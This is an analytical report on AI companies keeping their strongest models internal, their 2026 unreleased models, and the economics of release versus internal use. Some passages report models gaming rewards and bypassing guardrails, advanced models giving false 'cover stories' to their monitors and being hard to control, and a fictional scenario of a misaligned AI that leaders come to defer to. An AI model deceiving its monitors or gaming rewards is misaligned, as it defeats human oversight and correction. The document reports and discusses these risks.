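# Keeping the most capable AI models for internal use, and the risks of a single dominant developer

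## What do internal deployment and a monopoly developer mean?

Internal deployment means using an AI model for real work inside the company that built it. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, and OpenAI to its GPT models. Staff at both companies also use the models to write code, run experiments and build the next model, often before any customer can use them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI's employees had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

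A company can also choose never to release a model. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She also reported that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future top models internal permanently.

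A monopoly developer, or sole frontier developer, is a single company whose models are far more capable than any rival's. Internal deployment can occur without a monopoly, since five companies could each keep their best model to themselves. A monopoly developer could also sell its best model to anyone. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) considers the case where one company is far ahead and keeps its best model internal, and warns of a "crazy concentration of power inside the leading AI company".

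### From training to general release

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers guard them closely. A frontier model is at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Suppose a company sets out to build one.

The company first trains the model by adjusting its weights over weeks or months, initially on huge amounts of text and later through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and earns rewards for passing tests. Only the staff who run the training have any contact with the model at this stage. They save snapshots along the way, and a late snapshot may already be good enough to do useful work.

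Next, a larger group of employees, sometimes with outside experts, tests the model. They measure what it can do, look for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks, and try to provoke bad behaviour. The aim at this stage is to learn about the model.

Internal deployment means that staff across a company use its model for their own jobs. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, mentions human resources, legal and research departments as possible users, and notes that the model's autonomy can range from doing small self-contained tasks to running large parts of the company's work. Employees may get a different version from the one that customers eventually see. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that frontier companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may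 also read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

The developer may then choose a limited release, which gives access to selected outside organisations but not to the public. The essay *Model access for third parties* lists militaries and hardware suppliers as examples of partners that might receive a model nobody else can get. A general release opens the model to any customer who accepts the terms. Customers normally use it through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. The developer also adds refusals, filters and usage limits to the public version.

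Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other model's abilities. A developer can distil a large model that it keeps internal into a smaller, cheaper one for sale. Once a model is released, competitors who can query it can also try to distil it without permission.

A model can stop at any of these stages. It is an internal-only model if the company uses it for real work but does not give it to any outside customer or partner. This can last a few months or, as Pistillo allows, the model's entire lifetime.

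### Two definitions, and what each one leaves out

Researchers disagree about whether an internally deployed model must be available only to its developer. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper use much the same wording. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) reject this requirement. They define an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, meaning tasks that shape its research, development or core infrastructure. These tasks include AI research, safety research, generating training data and evaluating other models. They use the term "unreleased models" only for models that outsiders cannot access.

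They argue that for most concerns, it makes little difference who else has the model. If an AI agent with broad permissions is editing the code that trains its successor, outsiders want to know how closely anyone supervises it, and selling the same model doesn't make that supervision any closer. An unreleased model is different in that outsiders struggle to judge its abilities, and therefore how much damage thieves could do with it.

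This is persuasive, but the privileged-task test also has a gap. It would exclude a powerful model that only drafts contracts for the legal department, which Pistillo's broader usage would include. It is simplest to use "internal deployment" for what a model does inside the company and "internal-only" for whether anyone else can use it. A Claude model that Anthropic both sells and uses in its own research is internally deployed but not internal-only.

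### Where testing ends and use begins

In principle, purpose separates testing from use. A test produces knowledge about the model, and use produces something else that the company wants.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview before deploying it widely inside the company. Charnock and colleagues report that it set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment, meaning whether the model would act as its developer intends. OpenAI's research team used Codex, the company's coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases, where a mistake could have affected a real product.

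Much of what companies do internally falls between these two cases. In a passage quoted by Pistillo, Anthropic wrote that late in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 it deployed several snapshots for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and that uptake broadened over time. If an engineer gives such a snapshot a real bug to fix, the repair goes into the company's code and the team also learns how good the snapshot is. Stix and colleagues expect companies to discover many of their models' abilities, including harmful ones, through everyday use like this.

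Internal deployment can be harder to date than a public release, which has a version number and an announcement. Kwon and Casper argue that a model inside a company can pass from experiment to daily reliance as staff give it more tools, wider permissions and further training, with no single step that clearly counts as deployment. Some laws attach duties to deployment, so a company that keeps calling its work "evaluation" might postpone those duties.

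One way around the problem is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a model may not help to develop more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day period, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Safety work is exempt, so the rule depends on the kind of work the model does, and no one has to decide whether that work is a test.

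### AI that helps to build AI

AI research is the internal use of models that attracts the most concern. AI R&D automation is the use of AI models to do the research and engineering that produces new AI models. It comes in degrees. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which covers an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems. That is a lot of automation, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the work of choosing experiments and judging results Claude does.

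Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each AI model helps build a more capable successor. In its full form, no human takes part. Amodei says in the same coverage that Anthropic already runs a limited version, and that today's AI cannot run the full version but may be able to in the near future.

This could go wrong through misalignment or loss of control. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Reinforcement learning can encourage a mild form of it. Mills describes models that get better at "gaming" their rewards as they grow more capable, and that bypass safety guardrails when cheating brings a higher score. Loss of control is when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

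*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, links all four ideas. As AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* summarises it, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI R&D in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, the leaders of the company and of the government defer to Agent-5. No one dies in the scenario until 2030, but AI Futures Notes thinks the last useful moment to intervene comes before that December. The scenario isn't evidence that events will happen this way, but it explains why people who take the danger seriously look at what happens inside a company as well as what it sells.

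### Monopoly of capability and monopoly of sales

Competition law defines monopoly in terms of market power, roughly a firm's ability to keep prices above the competitive level or to shut rivals out of a market. Authorities usually begin by defining a market and looking at each firm's share of it. A sole frontier developer's monopoly depends instead on how much more capable its models are than everyone else's, regardless of its share of sales.

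A company that sells nothing could therefore hold a monopoly of capability. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Stix and colleagues infer that it would very likely keep every system it builds before then for internal use. If it became far more capable than its competitors, an authority that relied on market shares would miss its lead because the company would have no sales.

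The reverse is possible too. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and only a few cents per query to run. High training costs and low running costs favour whichever firm gets big first, since it can serve many more customers cheaply. That firm might make most of the sales even if a rival's model were just as capable.

The two kinds of monopoly could also become harder to tell apart. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that developers may do better to keep their best models and sell only the products they make with them. Such a company would leave the market for AI models, and any market power it had would be in the industries its products entered.

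A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match its best model, measured in months. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Outsiders can measure these gaps only from the models they can see. If one company releases each model immediately and an equally capable rival waits six months, the rival will look six months behind. Patel observes that as progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months means a larger difference in ability.

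### The four combinations

| | Best models on general release | Best models kept internal |
|---|---|---|
| **Several developers at the frontier** | Real: the trade that Big Technology describes as the custom until now, with developers selling their top models to all takers | Real: Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, each with models far stronger than those it sells |
| **One sole frontier developer** | Imagined: one company reaches superhuman AI alone and sells access to everybody at a high price | Imagined: Safe Superintelligence outpaces every rival and releases nothing on the way |

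Late 2026 belongs in the top right-hand cell. Several developers have similar public scores. In mid-November the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #195*, found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one composite index of AI ability and three points behind it on another. Google had also just released a new large model.

The evidence that the best models are internal is less direct, since it comes mainly from Mills's unnamed sources, but some public results support their account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mills's claim covers Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google. Anthropic has since moved further toward internal deployment by pausing the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

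Nobody outside the companies can rule out the bottom right-hand cell with much confidence, because the public scores compare only released models. One company's internal model could be well ahead of another's without affecting those scores.

These arrangements raise concerns about safety, accountability and power. Using a powerful model internally poses safety risks however many rivals the company has, because the model may be misaligned or an employee may use it in ways that break the law or the company's own rules (insider misuse). Accountability depends on what outsiders can check. A released model generates user complaints and independent research, but an internal-only model does not. Outsiders then rely on a risk report, which is the developer's own written assessment of its models' dangers, or on an embedded evaluator, an independent examiner inside the company with access close to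 an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to require embedded evaluators. The concern about power depends most on the number of developers, because a sole frontier developer that kept its best model internal would alone decide how the most capable AI in the world was used.

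## Which models have companies kept for themselves, and how do they use them?

OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for six months before its release in March 2023, while planning to sell it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back several more models for different reasons. Anthropic also disclosed a model that its staff use heavily and that it has no plans to sell.

| Model | Time inside | Who had access | What happened next |
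|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | From February 2026 | Staff, then a chosen group of partners from April | Anthropic released a successor in June |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | Since mid-July 2026 or earlier | Staff | No plans for a release |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Until early September 2026 | Staff, then approved testers | OpenAI released a restricted version |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Until late September 2026 | Staff | OpenAI cancelled the release |
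| Models behind mathematical results (both) | Autumn 2026, start unclear | Staff | The results are public, the models are not |
| Newer Claude models (Anthropic) | On hold in November 2026 | Unclear | Release waits for better filters against misuse |

### Claude Mythos Preview

In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical document dated 7 April 2026, Anthropic called the model its most capable to date and reported "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks. Anthropic did not release the model generally but gave certain customers a limited preview, partly to help defenders against cyberattacks. Its own staff used the model heavily, according to a separate Anthropic document on the model's risks.

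In October, Amodei defended Anthropic's record by saying it had held Mythos back for four months for safety, as Constantin reported in *I take responsibility* (2026), an article for the news site The Next Web. The delay ran from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay critical of Anthropic that quotes Amodei's post on X.

For the first five to ten weeks of those four months, depending on when in February the count starts, the model was internal-only. From April the partners had it too. The models released in June, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were different from the Preview. Anthropic (2026) described them as two configurations of "a new large language model". Amodei's four months therefore seem to run from the first use of the Preview inside the company to the launch of its successor, and the Preview itself may never have been generally released. Outsiders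 can check the April and June dates but have only Amodei's word for the February one.

### Model 2

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2. "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally," the company wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so staff were probably using the model by then.

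Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" and that Model 2 was one of them. The Spanish technology site Xataka reported that Anthropic considered the model too powerful to release. Xataka quoted no statement to that effect, and its report doesn't fit the reason Anthropic gave Axios, which had nothing to do with danger.

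Anthropic's staff use Model 2 for real work, despite the label "exploratory." The company wrote that they use it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work (tasks in which the model acts on its own over many steps) and generating data. Model 2 is therefore the clearest documented case so far of a company keeping a model for its own use.

The same report covers a Model 1. It is broadly similar to the Mythos models, and Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy it widely inside or outside the company, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi's (2026) close reading of the document. An unreleased model isn't necessarily a powerful one, since developers train plenty of models that nobody needs.

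How much better Model 2 is than Mythos 5 depends on the measure. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On that index Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Zvi equates with about a month of progress. The gap is much wider on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers:

| Model | Score on the researcher-substitution test |
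|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Mythos 5 scored below the older Preview on this test, so the test evidently doesn't track general ability very closely. Zvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't try to give it the broad range of skills that customers want. That would explain why it gains little on a general index but a lot on research. The percentages also don't measure what share of researchers a model could replace. Xataka reports that Anthropic doesn't believe Mythos 5 or Model 2 can replace its research staff.

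Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Because that earlier step was so large, Zvi infers from the comparison that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes. The wording doesn't support that much, since a noticeable gain could be much smaller than the earlier step and not amount to several releases.

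Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 less than three weeks after the disclosure, and wrote that they had the strongest overall cyber capabilities "of any model we have released". That comparison doesn't include Model 2, so the new models may or may not have surpassed it.

### How thoroughly did Anthropic test Model 2?

Xataka reported that Anthropic had not run its full set of tests on Model 2, because it didn't intend to release the model. The article paraphrases the risk report without quoting it, so the claim deserves some caution until someone checks it against the original passage.

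Anthropic did run some tests on Model 2. They produced the scores above, and Xataka reports that the company found the model's alignment no worse than that of Mythos 5 before approving it for internal use. If Anthropic did skip the rest, that is partly understandable, because many pre-release tests measure what a malicious customer could do with a model, and Model 2 has no customers. But a model that writes production code and generates data inside a frontier company needs tests of how it behaves with wide permissions and little supervision at least as much as a chatbot does.

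However, more testing might not have settled much. Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports". Its most concrete tests give a model specific tasks, and the newest models do so well on them that further gains in ability no longer change the score. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", but it attributed this to recent cybersecurity incidents, not to Model 2.

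The public has only a redacted version of the August report. Anthropic also redacted its document on Mythos Preview, where it explained that it removes passages that could help people misuse a model or would reveal commercially sensitive information. Details of how staff use an internal-only model could easily count as commercially sensitive. Anthropic let its technical employees read the full Mythos Preview document and promised it to some external reviewers.

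### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also had two cases within a month. In the first, it paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra in August to add stricter safeguards, after finding that the model was very good at cybersecurity tasks. It later concluded that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning the model can find previously unknown software flaws and build attacks on them without human help.

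OpenAI released Astra in early September. Business users in Daybreak, a programme for approved testers, received it first, and OpenAI planned a version with added guardrails for paying ChatGPT users, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the release had taken longer than the company hoped. Both versions block the model's most advanced cyber abilities, so OpenAI can sell Astra while withholding those abilities from nearly all customers.

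In the second case, OpenAI said on 28 September that it had abandoned plans for GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade, because the model frequently ignored instructions. The next day it launched a mid-range model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at one-fifth the price of the flagship, as Gulf News reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. A model that ignores instructions is a poor product as well as a hazard, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to abandon it. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do with a dangerous model that worked well.

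OpenAI continued the Astra line. By mid-November, less than two months later, Zvi was comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's scores with those of its rivals. It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra for real work. If they didn't, it was a failed release rather than an internal-only model.

### The models behind the mathematics

In autumn 2026 both companies publicised what their unreleased models had proved. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from one such model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with proofs in a formal language that a computer can check line by line. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

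Mills reported that a "research" version of Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Other specialists need to scrutinize such a proof at length before anyone can rely on it.

In both cases the company released the model's proofs but not the model itself. Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well, because readers can check a proof without knowing how it was produced. The proofs are good evidence that the models can reason at a very high level in one field. They don't show how many attempts failed, how the models behave as agents with access to company systems, or how long staff had been using them before the results came out.

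### A company with nothing to sell yet

Anthropic and OpenAI hold back some models while selling others. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded, planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

Safe Superintelligence restated that plan in July 2026, in SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026). The chip maker NVIDIA invested in the company and agreed to supply hardware that would raise the company's computing power about tenfold. NVIDIA did this after getting what the two companies called "rare access" to Safe Superintelligence's research, which suggests that others see little of it.

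SSI's plans looked less certain a month later, when an investor said the company would launch a first model within days, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The article, from an Israeli business newspaper, put the money SSI had raised so far at $7 billion. No launch is known to have followed. Investors sometimes misjudge or exaggerate a company's plans, and in July SSI and NVIDIA had not mentioned an earlier product.

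It is also unclear whether Safe Superintelligence has a powerful model to withhold. Sutskever said in July that its research was "worthy of scaling up", which implies that it had not yet trained anything on the scale of the largest developers. Investors have funded the company's plan, but there is little evidence so far that it has carried the plan out.

### What internal models do all day

Most of what the public knows about the everyday work of internal models comes from figures that companies publish about themselves. The most familiar is Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges, or accepts into the shared program that everyone works on. That share was more than 80% in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Anthropic's August risk report was less precise, describing the share as a "large majority" of the code merged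 into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The measure counts the code Claude wrote, regardless of who decided what it should do. Programmers also write a lot of routine code, and a model that wrote all of it could reach a high percentage without writing any of the difficult parts.

In September Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The company grades work by how much of it the model handles, and it counts work graded AL4, which people still supervise, as led by Claude. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models for the grading. Another rater might draw the line between leading and assisting elsewhere, and a small shift in that line could change the total a lot. The direction of change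 is more believable than the exact number, provided that Anthropic graded both months in the same way.

In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the research priorities. The definition also allows for a lot of human help during the tasks. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

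The two companies can't be ranked on these figures, because a share of code, a share of research and a job description aren't comparable. Both companies also had reasons to make their numbers sound impressive in 2026. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in November, and Gulf News said both firms had their eye on the stock market. They also published some less flattering information. In the August report, for instance, Anthropic acknowledged that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

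Even if the numbers are considerably overstated, they show that internal deployment at Anthropic is past the trial stage. If Claude writes most of the production code, a fault in an internal model can reach almost any system the company operates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei said that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

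### The debate over keeping future models inside

The debate Mills reported in November is the main evidence that this way of working could become permanent. Some of her sources wanted to stop training new models altogether, rather than just keep future ones internal.

According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. The sources said the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. They were particularly worried about the models' reasoning. Researchers have long watched for bad behaviour by reading the step-by-step notes a model writes before it answers, but the most advanced internal models reportedly write fewer of these notes and sometimes produce a false "cover story" for the people or programs that monitor them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be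 able to trick us successfully". Others thought the problem could be fixed.

In one option Mills describes, the companies would keep the models to themselves and offer the public products that draw on them for business, science and mathematics. The autumn's mathematical results already look something like this.

Neither company announced a decision. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson questioned the premise of the debate, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models.

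Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, a lot for a story of this kind, so the debate is hard to dismiss as the complaints of a few malcontents. But she names none of them, and she provides no test records that would let readers judge how much stronger the unreleased models are or how they escaped control. People frightened by a model also have more reason to call a reporter than colleagues who aren't. Later coverage adds little support. The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, for example, summarised the article without adding sources.

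Mills's sources called the unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones, which seems at odds with the August risk report, where Anthropic's general index put Model 2 about a month ahead of Mythos 5. Both can be true, since the accounts are three months apart and the sources may have had newer models in mind. There is good evidence that the debate exists, but not enough to establish how far ahead the unreleased models are.

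### Anthropic's hold on new releases

Six days after the article appeared, on 30 November, Amodei published the second part of his essay on pacing AI and announced several measures at Anthropic. These included a delay in training and a pause in releases, which apply to different models. In the news coverage, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with the delay, while *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) led with the pause.

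Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next frontier Claude model from November to January. That model doesn't exist yet, so the delay doesn't withhold it from the public. The delay also doesn't affect the models already on sale, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He wanted time to protect the company's weights better and to improve alignment, and the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects. He might extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

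Anthropic's pause in releases affects models it has already trained. The pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up, Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to Tech Trenches, it applies only to some newer models and lasts until the filters that detect misuse improve. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, on 9 November, so customers could still buy recent models.

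Anthropic has set a condition for ending this delay, but no date. The delay differs from a decision never to release as long as Anthropic expects to meet the condition. It could still become one without an announcement if each new model needs better filters than the last. The hold covers only general release, which seems to leave Anthropic free to offer these models to selected partners, as it did with Mythos Preview. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally as well as commercially, so staff may also have had to wait for some of them.

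No frontier developer appears to have declared a particular model too dangerous to ever release. Model 2 comes closest to being permanently withheld, but Anthropic presented it as a routine experiment and said only that it did not "currently" plan to release it.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify any of this, since they never saw the original training date and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The essay does cite firmer evidence from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed on 26 October, in which the company had already told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. Because a false statement there would expose Anthropic to legal action, Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did delay something.

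## Why would a company stop releasing its best model?

Anthropic gave safety as its reason for pausing new releases. A company could also keep its best model internal to make more money, if the model is worth more for the company's own research than as a product. Companies with close rivals and sole frontier developers both face this choice, though competition affects the decision.

### What a release brings in

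The main benefit of releasing a model is revenue, and Anthropic's revenue grew very fast in 2026. The table shows the company's latest revenue and its latest spending on computing power and infrastructure.

| | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | From the prospectus for its share sale |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | From the prospectus |
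| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | About $17 billion | About $5 billion | Reported after the prospectus |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | $50 billion a year | Not known | Unconfirmed, from unnamed sources |

Computing cost Anthropic more than its entire revenue in 2025, but less than a third of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. These totals combine the computing used to serve customers with the computing used for research. The 2025 figures come from Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), the early 2026 figures from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), and the third-quarter figures from Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

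OpenAI's figure is much less certain. One of two people who spoke to Reuters about OpenAI's finances said the company expected to reach $70 billion a year by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. Axios had already reported a figure near $70 billion in September, also from unnamed sources, so the two reports either conflict or measure different things.

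Revenue also helps a company attract investors. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November from its public share sale and a private one, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The listing probably helps with recruitment too, since researchers can now see colleagues getting rich from their shares. Users also try things that a company's own testers don't think of. Stix and colleagues note that released systems are more likely to benefit from feedback from many kinds of user.

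### What a release costs

A developer has to do a lot of work before it can sell a model. Patel lists filters for dangerous requests, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, publicity and legal work. The developer also has to train the model in skills that customers want but AI research doesn't require, such as designing slides or making animated videos.

Customers also use computing power that researchers could have used. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described a leaked draft in which Anthropic said the model that became Mythos Preview was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Around the same time, Anthropic tightened its subscribers' usage limits at peak hours to manage demand.

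A release can also help rivals through distillation, which means training their own models on the released model's outputs. The company with the best model has the most to lose from being copied this way. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic hadn't signed an industry letter defending distillation as a widely used technique, though we can't infer much about Anthropic's reasons from that.

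Finally, a release can provoke the public or the government. Patel thinks AI may be able to do some white-collar jobs from start to finish within a year or two. If each new model then threatens another group of workers, companies may fear that releases will provoke a political reaction that internal research would not. Governments already take an interest in who gets new models. According to Tech Trenches' *Amodei and Altman Got the AI Gate They Wanted* (2026), US officials individually approved each of the roughly twenty organisations that first received OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June. The essay is a polemic, so its account warrants some caution.

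However, a company can't avoid all hostility by keeping its models internal, because it still needs data centres. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) links the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections partly to scepticism about data centres.

### Why the balance might shift

Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that companies would have growing reasons to stop releasing their best systems. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. If a model could do their job, a company with hundreds of researchers might gain the equivalent of tens of millions, and the faster research could be worth far more to it than the income from selling access. They also expected that the first company to build human-level AI would gain an advantage that rivals couldn't reverse. A company that believed this would have good reason to keep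 competitors from using its best model and to tell them little about it.

In December 2026, Patel argued that companies would have less reason to release their best models as AI speeds up AI research. Each week that staff spent preparing a product would hold back research more, because research would be moving faster. Release would also bring less benefit, since a company would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by getting a little more use out of its current models. He therefore expected the delay between internal use and release to grow, along with the gap in ability between internal and released models.

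Both arguments depend on internal models greatly speeding up research and on the leader keeping the gains. Anthropic's plans offer some support for the first condition. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi's reading of the prospectus, identifies recursive self-improvement as the core of the company's business plan and says Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals without it. But Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

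Patel also cites a leaked investor letter by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* reports that Aschenbrenner expects Claude to automate 95% of Anthropic's research by November 2027. He also thinks Anthropic's revenue could reach an annual rate of $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under heavy restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important*.

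These forecasts imply opposing incentives. Automated research would make computing power more valuable inside the company, but revenue of $1.2 trillion would make it very expensive to turn customers away. Aschenbrenner is also not a neutral forecaster, since Anthropic is one of his fund's largest investments and he is married to Amodei's chief of staff.

### An example with invented numbers

To illustrate the trade-off with made-up numbers, suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and can use each one for customers or for research. It has a new model and an older one. Its researchers will use the new model whether or not the company releases it.

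If the company releases the new model, customers use 40 units and pay $3 billion a month. Safeguards, legal work and other release costs come to $0.2 billion, which leaves $2.8 billion. Research gets the other 60 units.

If the company keeps the new model internal and sells only the older one, customers use 20 units and pay $2 billion. The company has already done the release work for the older model, so it keeps the full $2 billion. Research gets 80 units.

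Keeping the new model internal therefore costs the company $0.8 billion a month and gives research 20 extra units of computing power. If progress is proportional to computing power, those units produce a fifth of what all 100 would produce in a month. The company does better to keep the model internal if that fifth is worth more than $0.8 billion, which means a full month's progress from all 100 units would be worth more than $4 billion.

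A rival can make release more attractive. Suppose one is about to release an equally good model. If the company offers only its older model, half of its customers leave, and the rest pay $1 billion and use 10 units. Keeping the new model internal now costs $1.8 billion a month and frees 30 units, so a full month's progress has to be worth at least $6 billion to justify it.

| Invented case | Monthly income if released | Monthly income if kept internal | Extra units for research | Value at which keeping it internal pays |
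|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | $2.8 billion | $2.0 billion | 20 | $4 billion |
| Equal rival about to release | $2.8 billion | $1.0 billion | 30 | $6 billion |
| Equal rival, and a price war | $2.2 billion | $1.0 billion | 30 | $4 billion |
| No close rival, higher release costs | $2.4 billion | $2.0 billion | 20 | $2 billion |

The third case shows that competition doesn't always favour release. If the rival forces the company to cut the price of its new model by a fifth, the new model earns less and the threshold falls back to $4 billion. A close race might also make each month of progress more valuable. In the last case, release costs rise to $0.6 billion a month, as Patel predicts they will, and the threshold drops by half.

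Real research probably doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, because experiments also take time and need good ideas. That would raise every threshold in the table. If a few customers would pay far more than the rest, a limited release to them could still be worthwhile after a general release no longer was.

Nobody knows what a month of progress is worth to a real company, but it could be a lot. Anthropic's market value was about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Paypers. A month of progress that raised that value by 1% would be worth $13 billion, more than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But investors don't seem to reward research for its own sake. Hindustan Times notes that Anthropic's shares fell after one of its researchers announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although share prices fall for many reasons.

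### Can a company afford to hold back?

The strongest commercial reason to keep selling the best model is that the company needs revenue to pay for data centres. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has committed at least $265.6 billion to cloud services, computing and infrastructure through June 2030. Business Standard puts the figure at $518 billion over the coming years, and Zvi counts roughly $800 billion. The totals probably differ because they cover different periods and kinds of agreement.

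Anthropic could pay for much of this without revenue from customers. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it raised roughly $105 billion more by selling shares in November, not counting shares that existing holders sold. Together these would cover about nine-tenths of the lowest total, before salaries and other costs, but less than half of the $518 billion. So Anthropic could probably survive a long interruption in sales, though it would eventually need customers.

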